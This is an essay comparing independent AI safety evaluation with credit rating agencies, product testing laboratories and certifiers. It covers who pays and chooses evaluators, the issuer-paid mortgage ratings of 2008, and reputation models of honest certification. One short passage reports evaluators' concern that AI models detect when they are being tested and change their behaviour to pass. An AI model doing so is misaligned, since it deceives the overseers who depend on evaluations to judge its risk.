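# What credit raters, product testing laboratories and test publishers teach about independent AI evaluation

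## What independence means for an evaluator

Independent evaluation means that someone other than a product's maker tests it and reports what they find. Bond investors and shoppers have relied on it for decades, and in September 2026 the heads of two AI companies promised to make more use of it. On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do something similar, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture for the work. In its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding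 independent evaluation".

An evaluation involves three parties. The evaluator tests, rates, audits or certifies another party's product or practice and reports a judgment. The evaluated party is the company responsible for that product or practice, such as a bond issuer, a manufacturer, a software vendor or an AI developer. The relying party acts on the judgment. It may be an investor, a shopper, a regulator, a university or the public, and it often has no contract with the evaluator.

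People want such judgments because the seller knows more than the buyer. A firm that makes electric heaters knows how many came back with scorched cords, and the shopper doesn't. The firm's own assurance on the box is little help, because a firm with a dangerous heater would print the same words. This hurts honest makers too. If buyers can't tell a safe heater from a dangerous one, they won't pay extra for the safe one, so its maker also wants an outsider's judgment and may well offer to pay for it. This partly explains why evaluated parties so often pay for their own evaluations, without anyone intending fraud.

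AI companies know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and publishing more would close only part of that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders can see little of how the leading companies build, test and safeguard their systems, and accepts that many of the details should stay confidential. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says it keeps some information confidential because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. So an outside evaluator has to examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf and report a conclusion. Everyone else can rely only on the evaluator's word and what they know about the evaluator's position.

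Standards bodies sort evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party evaluation, a customer checks it, as when a supermarket inspects a supplier's farm. A third-party evaluation is done by someone who neither makes nor buys the product. AI companies do a good deal of first-party testing. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

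A third party can still have a stake in the result. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises. Each company was testing models built by a competitor. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own models or better, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI's findings on Claude 4 were also mixed. Neither company's findings look deliberately harsh or lenient, but each company had a reason to find fault with a competitor and, because its own models were being tested at the same time, a reason to go easy. A reader can't tell from the results whether either reason had any effect.

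### Five questions about independence

People tend to use "independent" as though an evaluator either is or isn't. The word covers at least five questions, and an evaluator can do well on some of them and badly on others:

1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who chooses the evaluator?
3. Who sets the scope and the criteria of the evaluation?
4. Who controls what the evaluator may see and what it may publish?
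5. Who checks the evaluator?

Discussions of evaluator independence focus mostly on who pays. Under issuer-pays, a term from the bond market, the evaluated party pays for its evaluation, so the evaluator may lose its next contract if its judgment is harsh. Under subscriber-pays, the people who use the judgments pay for them. Under pooled funding, many parties contribute money, and a body that the evaluated party does not control distributes it to evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that a direct fee is only one way money can influence an evaluator's judgment. The evaluator can also come to depend on repeat work from one company, and its staff can own shares in that company or hope for a job there later. The paper cites as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from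 the energy company Enron while auditing its books.

An evaluator can also benefit from a company without being paid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says that it takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses, and that both give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

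A company that chooses its evaluators has much the same power over them as one that pays them, because an evaluator that isn't invited back has nothing to evaluate, whoever funds it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on rules for AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Her account is second-hand and she named nobody, but evaluators are unlikely to make up something so unflattering about themselves. Choice also makes rating shopping possible, in which a company sounds out several evaluators and uses only the most favourable result.

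An evaluation's scope and criteria determine what a clean report can mean. A laboratory that examines only a heater's cord can honestly report that it found no fault even if the thermostat is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn of an "abstraction error" in AI, where someone examines one component in isolation, such as a model, and draws a conclusion about the risk posed by the whole system or company. They want auditors to define the measures themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Even without changing the criteria, a company can limit an evaluation by allowing too few days for it.

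An evaluator that is free to run its tests as it chooses can still lose control of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have had no way of knowing that evidence was missing.

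Someone needs to check the evaluator because the people relying on its work usually can't judge that work any better than they could judge the product. One remedy is accreditation, in which an authoritative body states that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do certain work. Another is the back-check, in which a second party repeats some of the measurements, usually on a random sample. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The AI body could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. It would need oversight too, and the proposal gives the government final approval of its standards. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggested a simpler check to Jefferson Public Radio: evaluators should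 share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This helps only to the extent that companies allow the results to be released.

Suppose a charity pays a laboratory to test one firm's heaters, but the firm chooses the laboratory, selects the three heaters to be tested and can suppress the report. A competing firm pays for its own test, but a regulator draws the laboratory's name from a list, and the laboratory buys the heaters in ordinary shops and publishes whatever it finds. A sensible shopper would trust the second report more, even though the manufacturer paid for it.

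Separating these questions also helps in reading proposals. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside an AI company, to be "meaningfully independent". The minimum terms that AFP quoted were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. A company could meet all of these terms while choosing its own evaluator and paying it a flat fee. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the signatories also asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff. Those demands belong to the fourth question.

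### Competence, bias and the look of bias

A laboratory with no ties to any manufacturer will still get wrong results if its thermometer is faulty. Anthropic accordingly lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for its evaluators. In safety testing, an incompetent evaluator's mistakes can favor the maker, as a biased evaluator's do, because a tester who doesn't know where to look finds no faults. Outsiders can't tell from a clean report whether the product was safe, the evaluator missed a fault, or the evaluator chose not to report one.

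In a field as small as AI evaluation, requiring more independence can mean accepting less expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who previously worked on nuclear systems, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit work. These seem right for reducing bias, but they would also keep some qualified people out of a profession that Brundage and colleagues want to grow quickly.

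Ties like these are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone altered a finding. Financial auditors distinguish independence of mind, which is actual freedom from influence, from independence in appearance, which means that an informed outsider would see no good reason to doubt that freedom. METR has disclosed, as NPR reported, that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of the people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to AFP, METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which doesn't address the personal ties.

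There is some evidence on whether evaluators are independent in mind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the second judgement. But a friendly evaluator might want one modest disagreement on the record, so a single report can't settle the matter. Appearance therefore matters even when the evaluator is honest. Relying parties can't inspect an evaluator's mind, so they judge it by the ties they can see, and an accurate report doesn't help them if they don't believe it.

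### What AI evaluators do and what they deliver

Much AI evaluation consists of giving a system questions or tasks and analysing how it responds. Capability tests measure whether it can do things such as finish a long programming job without help, find and exploit a security hole, or acquire resources for itself. A company that finds strong hacking or biology skills in its system may add safeguards, for instance by making the public version refuse certain requests. Other evaluators test those safeguards by trying to get round them, which is part of what the industry calls red-teaming. Others look for bad behaviour that nobody requested, such as lying or taking actions outside the assigned task. Evaluators also review companies themselves, reading internal documents and interviewing staff to see whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

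Even fully independent evaluations have limits. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited what he considered fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

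People now call much of this work "auditing", but it can produce quite different kinds of judgment. A test result records what happened under given conditions, for example that a model completed 14 of 20 tasks. It doesn't settle whether 14 is too many, and anyone with the same access can repeat the test. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product or process meets a specified standard, so certification requires a standard to exist first. The answer is normally yes or no, so the pressure on the evaluator is greatest when a result is close to the pass mark.

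An audit opinion is a judgment, with a stated degree of confidence, on whether someone else's claims hold up. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. They set out four levels of assurance, with the auditor relying more on what the company supplies at the lower levels. The first level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

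Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit so far. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She still thinks auditing is a valuable role to aim for. If she is right about the state of the science, much of what companies call an audit in 2026 is closer to an expert investigation, and its worth depends heavily on the judgment of the people who carried it out.

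A rating places something on a scale and is often a forecast. A bond rating, for example, is an opinion about how likely the issuer is to repay. One default doesn't prove it wrong, because even very safe bonds occasionally default. It takes many ratings and several years of outcomes to expose rating inflation, where an evaluator gives higher ratings than its own evidence supports. Ratings are therefore probably the easiest of the four kinds of judgment to bias without anyone noticing, and for decades credit rating agencies sold them to the companies whose bonds they rated.

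## Credit ratings before 2008, when issuers paid

A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The issuer, usually a company or a government, promises to pay interest and repay the money on a fixed date, and the investor's main worry is that it won't. Rating agencies give their opinion of that risk as a letter grade. On the scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P), AAA is the safest grade, followed by AA, A and BBB. Investors call these four "investment grade" and everything below them "speculative" or "junk". Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. A higher grade saves the issuer money, because investors accept less interest on a bond they think is safe.

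Investors paid for the first ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed railroad bonds. No law or rule referred to his grades, and public information largely explained them. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose. Investors evidently gave his opinion some weight, since they now wanted a higher return for holding the bond.

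### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

Moody's, the firm that grew out of the book, began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) explains why. A published rating is hard to keep from people who haven't paid for it. Subscribers could photocopy the manuals, and other traders could infer a rating by watching the bond's price. Capital markets were also becoming larger and more complicated, and the agencies said that subscriptions no longer paid for the staff they needed. Issuers had reason to pay because well-informed investors will pay more for a sound bond, and the fee is tiny compared with the sum an issuer raises.

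Charging issuers also seemed likely to improve ratings, because an issuer that wanted a rating would show the agency confidential figures. Under the old model, the agencies had used the same public information as everyone else, and according to Bush their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, add that an agency that depends on subscribers prefers market prices to reveal little, because nobody subscribes for information they can already get from prices. When issuers pay, the agency can publish its ratings to everyone at once. These were reasonable arguments for charging issuers, and by 2011 issuers had paid for 99 percent of the outstanding ratings from agencies that US regulators recognized.

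Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, so for a time the same bond could carry one rating its issuer had paid for and one it hadn't. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) tested the effect of the change by comparing the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did until S&P also began charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), a saving the researchers put at $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

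In the version published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Paying issuers may have given S&P confidential information that justified higher ratings, and such information might well matter more for weak companies, but it's hard to see why good news should depend on the size of the fee. The study is therefore strong evidence that payment affects ratings. However, it compares S&P's ratings with another agency's, so it can't by itself establish whether S&P's earlier or later ratings were more accurate. The effect is also small compared with the downgrades of 2007 and 2008, when a great many bonds fell four whole grades, from AAA to the top of the junk range.

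### How a pool of mortgages became AAA bonds

Most of the bonds that fell so far were backed by home loans. An investment bank, called the arranger, pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. The worst trouble came from subprime mortgages, which lenders made to people with poor credit records or people they had barely checked. No agency would have rated an ordinary subprime loan AAA, but the arranger could still create AAA bonds from a pool of them by dividing the pool into layers, called tranches, and having the lower tranches take the losses first.

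Suppose a pool holds 1,000 loans of $200,000 each, or $200 million. The arranger divides it like this:

| Tranche | Size | Takes losses |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $170 million | last, once the pool has lost $30 million |
| AA and A | $14 million | after the first $16 million |
| BBB | $6 million | after the first $10 million |
| Unrated | $10 million | first |

If 100 borrowers default and the sale of each house recovers half the loan, the pool loses $10 million. That loss wipes out the unrated tranche, but everyone else still gets their money. The AAA investors are safe until losses pass $30 million, so their bonds deserve a higher rating than the loans behind them. In typical subprime deals before the crisis, AAA tranches made up 80 to 95 percent of the total.

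The agency's main decision is how big the cushion under the AAA tranche has to be. If it accepts only $20 million, the arranger can sell $180 million of AAA bonds from the same loans. AAA bonds sell for the highest price, so the smaller cushion makes the deal more profitable. A rating agency could therefore be generous to an arranger by asking for a few percent less cushion, without giving anything an obviously absurd rating.

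The lower tranches were harder to sell, according to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to explain the crisis. Arrangers put them into another pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches as well. Say a CDO buys the $6 million BBB tranche from each of 100 pools like the one above. The agency reasons that 100 bonds backed by houses all over the country won't fail together, and gives much of the CDO an AAA rating. Then house prices fall everywhere. In each pool 200 borrowers default, and each sale recovers only 40 percent of the loan, so the pool loses $24 million. The original AAA tranches still pay in full, but all 100 BBB tranches are worthless, so the CDO's AAA bonds are worthless too.

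Real CDOs had this weakness. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that, on average, 70 percent of the securities in them were mortgage or home equity bonds and another 19 percent were tranches of other housing CDOs. About three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, near the top of the housing market. Sihan Shu of Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that bet against such bonds, told the commission that each mortgage bond already contained loans from the same big states, so combining more of them added little diversification.

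The business also had few customers. An agency that rates corporate bonds deals with the finance chiefs of hundreds of companies. For mortgage bonds, it dealt with what Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, calls a handful of arrangers, each of which brought it many deals. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS were among the leading arrangers of CDOs. Lucas, a former analyst at Moody's and UBS, quotes the New York attorney general's account that the agencies reviewed a proposed pool for free and the bank paid only the agency it eventually hired. An agency that insisted on a thicker cushion against losses could go unpaid for its review and displease a client that would have another deal to place the next month.

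The three largest rating agencies doubled their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products, according to a statement by the chairman of a Senate investigation, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Moody's revenue from such products rose 523 percent between 1998 and 2007, according to figures that Phil Angelides, the inquiry commission's chairman, read at a hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. He said Moody's gave an AAA rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006.

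In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began to downgrade mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The 2011 Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* says that on a single day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The report's chapter on ratings says that the agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings in this market to junk, though its formal findings say only "many". A downgrade from AAA to junk meant that the agency now considered the security far riskier than it had said when it collected its fee, often only a year or two earlier, but not necessarily that the investor had lost everything.

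### Did issuer-pays cause the failure?

Bush calls issuer-pays the "root cause" of the agencies' conflicts of interest and of the inflated ratings that followed. That claim depends on four premises: arrangers paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere; the agencies could raise a rating without anyone noticing; they did so to please arrangers; and the ratings would have been roughly right if someone else had paid.

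Arrangers paid the agencies and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies also had wide latitude to give generous ratings. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, examined the three big agencies and found that none had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, HousingWire reported. There was also little history to check ratings against. Scott Simon of PIMCO, an investment firm that stopped managing new CDOs partly because the underlying loans were getting worse, complained that the agencies were applying lax methods to new types of loan with almost no record of repayment. An agency could choose a favorable assumption about house prices that no one could have proved wrong at the time.

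It is much harder to show that the agencies used this room to please arrangers, because an honest agency with a bad model would have given the same AAA ratings. The Senate chairman said that they did it for the money. His investigators published emails from 2006 and early 2007 in which agency employees worried about the housing market, one of them comparing it to a hurricane coming up from Florida, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The emails show that some staff saw trouble coming while the ratings stayed high, but they don't show whether fees were the reason. In 2013 the US Department of Justice sued S&P, alleging that concern for market share and profit had led it to inflate ratings. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015, so no court ruled on the allegation.

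Statistical evidence comes a little closer to showing that issuers' payments influenced ratings. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) describes a study of 30 years of Moody's ratings by professors at Indiana University, American University and Rice. They found that Moody's had rated structured products, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, significantly more generously than corporate bonds, and that its leniency increased with the revenue each class of product brought in. This is the pattern we would expect if payment influenced ratings. But the most lucrative products were also the newest and most complicated, where honest mistakes were most likely, and a comparison between broad classes can't easily separate bias from error. Jiang and colleagues do separate them by comparing ratings of the same bond, but only for ordinary corporate bonds thirty years earlier.

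The agencies' defense is that they misjudged the housing market along with everyone else. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the inquiry commission that in early 2007 Moody's had believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses. Weill ran the Moody's team that monitored those securities, so he had an interest in saying this. The behavior of the banks is better evidence. *The Madness*, the commission's chapter on the final years of the boom, reports that arrangers were keeping more and more of the top tranches themselves, and that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS apparently didn't accept or even understand the risks. By April 2008 UBS alone had recognized $37.4 billion of subprime losses. If the banks had knowingly extracted false AAA ratings, they would have been foolish to keep the bonds. One department of a large bank can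 fool another, but losses on this scale suggest that many people with no rating fee to protect believed the ratings.

Still, the mistake was avoidable. Lucas lists several warnings from the time. In December 2006 the chief economist of UBS predicted that house prices would fall 15 percent. In February 2007 analysts at JP Morgan looked at 40 subprime bonds with the lowest investment grade, BBB-, and estimated that a 3 percent fall in house prices would make 36 of them default. Several hedge funds had read the loan documents and bet accordingly. The agencies had access to the same information and, because they worked on the deals, probably more. A shared error about house prices therefore doesn't explain why firms whose job was to assess this risk took so little interest in evidence that was unfavorable to their clients.

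A better defense is that issuers paid for corporate bond ratings too, and those ratings had no comparable collapse. Issuer-pays had been in place for more than thirty years by 2007. Bush notes that as late as 2003, the SEC concluded that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts of interest. If the source of the money were enough to ruin ratings, corporate ratings should have collapsed too, and much sooner. Lucas suggests they held up because many investors in US corporate bonds insisted on an S&P rating, so a company that disliked its grade couldn't easily do without one, and because no single company mattered much to S&P's income. The arrangers of mortgage securities had far more leverage, and hardly anyone knew how to assess their product. So calling issuer-pays the "root cause" seems too strong. It gave the agencies a reason to be generous in both markets, but little restrained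 them in mortgages.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank that defends issuer-pays, also points out that over ten years, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often than bonds with lower ones, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. A roughly correct ranking can help an investor choose between two tranches, but it doesn't protect one who bought an AAA mortgage bond because AAA corporate bonds had always been safe. Rating inflation means that grades are too high, and an agency can inflate every grade while still ranking the bonds correctly.

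### Would another payer have done better?

Investors can want flattering ratings too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research, which the researchers call preliminary, in which participants' ratings leaned toward their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that sold its ratings to investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. He attributes this to some investors having to hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, which makes them want good ratings on risky, high-yield bonds. Neither study suggests that investor-paid ratings are as inflated as the mortgage ratings were, but both make it doubtful that changing who pays gets rid of the problem.

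Lucas goes further and argues that S&P's ratings would have been bad whoever paid. He uses his own test and doesn't discuss the study by Jiang and colleagues, although people sometimes treat his paper as a reply to it. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and almost none after the end of 2007. With no new deals to win, S&P had no fees to gain by pleasing arrangers. If fees alone had kept its ratings high, S&P should have lowered them quickly.

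The ratings came down slowly. In April 2008, analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely traded index would fail to repay in full, and in the end even more did. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. By July the UBS analysts expected 257 bonds to lose everything, which all of them eventually did, and S&P still rated 39 of these investment grade. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the ability to judge credit, and he blames this indirectly on the issuer-pays model. For decades, he argues, S&P could make money without being good at its job, helped by rules that required investors to use ratings, and so its skills declined.

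But S&P had other reasons to go slowly. Downgrading a bond from AAA to junk in 2008 meant admitting that the 2006 rating had been badly wrong, when angry investors were looking for someone to blame. Lucas thinks faster downgrades would have helped S&P's reputation. He may be right, but people under attack often defend their earlier judgments, however skilled they are. The test also measures how S&P monitored old ratings, which isn't quite the same task as setting new ones while dealing with a client. Lucas also has connections that could bias his assessment. He measures S&P largely against research from UBS, where he was then an analyst, and he later spent ten years at Moody's, S&P's main competitor.

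His own appendix contains a case that fits the simpler explanation better. Fitch, the third big agency, had won its place in this market by offering arrangers higher ratings, and its original ratings were at least as high as S&P's. Once the deals stopped, Fitch was the quickest to downgrade. Across the 815 subprime CDO tranches that both Fitch and S&P rated, Fitch had cut its ratings by an average of 8.4 notches by December 2007, compared with 1.9 at S&P. Fitch's analysts could evidently recognize a bad bond but had been more generous while there were deals to win. They may have learned fast in the second half of 2007, but the timing looks suspicious. Together, the two agencies' records suggest that fees can distort the judgment of competent people and that removing the fees doesn't make anyone competent. Lucas proposes making agencies earn at least half of their combined income from ratings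 and research by selling research to investors, who would have no reason to buy it unless it was good.

### How close AI evaluation comes to mortgage ratings

A company that pays for an evaluation of its AI model is more like an arranger than an ordinary corporate borrower. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator who loses one of them as a client loses a sizable part of the market. The product is new and complicated, as mortgage bonds were, and mistakes can take a long time to surface. A report that a model poses little risk of catastrophe may look correct for years, either because the evaluator was right or because everyone was lucky. Some claims are quicker to check. If an evaluator reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of computer system and customers use it to do so within a month, the evaluator will be embarrassed.

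AI evaluators have no equivalent to a record of defaults. Rating agencies had decades of corporate bankruptcies to learn from, and even their mortgage ratings were tested within about three years, when the bonds paid or didn't. Traders also priced the same risks every day, which is how Lucas can show that S&P was behind the market before the final losses arrived. AI systems have caused incidents, but there aren't thousands of comparable cases to check evaluators' reports against, and there is no market price for the danger a model poses. An AI evaluator could be too generous for years without any statistics to show it.

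The method of Jiang and colleagues would still work, because it doesn't depend on observing defaults. It requires two evaluators who judge the same product on a comparable scale, only one of whom the maker pays. If the paid evaluator is regularly more favorable than the other, and most favorable when the contract is largest, there is reason to worry well before anything goes wrong. But at present AI companies rarely give two evaluators the same access to the same model, and the evaluators don't share a scale.

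## When reputation keeps a paid certifier honest

Rating agencies accused of being corrupted by issuers' fees usually reply that issuers pay for ratings because investors believe them, so an agency that sold false ratings would soon lose its business. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* supports this argument with a model in which reputation is enough to make issuer-paid ratings reflect sound assessments, although issuers can still hide the ratings they dislike.

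The argument should work for any certifier that takes money from the companies it judges. It has four premises:

1. A certificate is valuable only because relying parties believe it.
2. If the certifier inflates a result, they are likely to find out.
3. Once they find out, they stop believing the certifier and its clients leave.
4. The business it then loses is worth more than what it gained by inflating the result.

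If all four are true, even a certifier that cares only about money will be honest. This matters because the case for having the issuer pay is strong when honesty is guaranteed. *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey by Jeon and Lovo (2013), describes a model by Stahl and Strausz in which the certifier always tells the truth. In that model, society does better when the issuer pays than when investors do.

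### A simple condition for honesty

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. It is only an illustration, much simpler than the models economists use. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of π each period for as long as people trust it. By inflating one report it can gain an extra g immediately. The chance that anyone catches it is p, and if that happens it loses all its later profits. The certifier values money one period from now at a fraction δ of money today (economists call δ the discount factor). The next period's profit is therefore worth δπ today, the one after that δ²π, and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

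g ≤ pδπ/(1 − δ)

Suppose π is 10 and δ is 0.9, so the certifier's future is worth 90. If the chance of being caught is 0.5, the limit is 45, and the certifier should turn down any bribe smaller than four and a half periods' profit. If the chance is 0.1, and the certifier is just as greedy and has the same reputation to lose, the limit is 9, and a bribe worth one period's profit is enough to corrupt it.

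The calculation leaves out conscience and lawsuits, both of which favor honesty. It also assumes that clients leave a certifier they have caught being dishonest, which they don't always do. Arthur Andersen lost its credibility and went out of business after the Enron scandal. By contrast, Jeon and Lovo note that the big rating agencies remained very powerful even after their mortgage ratings collapsed and they lost their reputations. Between 2003 and 2008 the SEC gave seven more agencies the official status that many investment rules required, but this had little effect on the big three, which had about 95 percent of the market. Issuers still needed ratings, and investors were used to the ones from the big three.

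Andersen's case also fits the theory poorly. The firm's punishment was extremely severe, but the prospect of it hadn't stopped the firm from approving Enron's accounts. One possible reason is that everyone in a firm shares its reputation, while the rewards for pleasing a client go mainly to the people who manage that client. They may expect to have left or retired before anything comes out.

### Why honesty needs high fees

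In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) works out what a certifier must earn to stay honest. In his model, a new seller arrives each period with one product, whose quality is between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they believe the quality to be and learn the actual quality only after buying. Without a certifier, they would pay 1/2, the average, for every product. An honest certifier charges a fee to measure the quality and announce it. Sellers of good products pay the fee, and the others sell uncertified at a lower price.

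But the certifier can also secretly offer to skip a seller's test and certify the product as perfect in return for a bribe. Strausz calls this capture. Buyers who discover a false certificate never trust the certifier again, so it risks the profit on all its future honest work. If its fee barely covers the cost of testing, it has hardly any profit to lose.

Assume that testing costs nothing and that a bribe is worth as much to the certifier as it costs the seller. By Strausz's formula, a fee of 0.05 keeps the certifier honest only if it is very patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.955. A fee of 0.13 lowers that minimum to about 0.9, and a fee of 0.25, which brings in the most profit from honest work, lowers it to 0.857.

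More surprisingly, Strausz finds that honesty can require a fee even higher than that. At a higher fee only better products get certified, so the average uncertified product is also better and sells for more. Its seller then has less to gain from a false certificate and won't pay as large a bribe. The effect is tiny in this example, where raising the fee from 0.25 to 0.29 lowers the required discount factor from 0.857 to 0.854. The broader result, that very cheap certification deserves suspicion, seems more useful in practice.

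A certifier can also cheat without taking a bribe, by charging for work it doesn't do properly. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests of cattle for BSE (mad cow disease), apparently mainly to save money. When this came to light, the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 animals in January 2002. In the simple condition, g includes savings like these.

Strausz's model also gives a reason to have outside certifiers. A maker could build its own reputation for describing its products truthfully, but by lying it would risk only its own future sales. A certifier that works for a hundred makers risks its income from all of them if it lies for one, and it can collect only that one maker's bribe. The same reasoning favors a single certifier. If two certifiers share the market in the illustration above, each earns 5 instead of 10, and at p = 0.5 the limit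 falls from 45 to 22.5, but the bribes are no smaller.

All of this assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate, which is the condition under which reputation works best. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would need a more complicated theory.

He ends with a warning about the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal. He argues that by taking work away from auditors, the law reduced what they had to lose and may have made capture more likely. This is a fair point about total income, but elsewhere in the paper he describes the consulting contracts as the way Enron allegedly rewarded Andersen for favorable audits. Extra business can help keep an auditor honest if it comes from other people who want accurate work, but it can't do much if it comes from a client who is free to cancel it after a harsh report.

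### Complex products, trusting investors and booms

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find in *Rating the raters* that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Jeon and Lovo explain that the fee for a high rating rises with the agency's reputation, so an agency with an excellent name has the most to gain from inflating, even though it also has the most to lose.

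As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the three big agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years. An honest mistake about house prices would also explain the increase.

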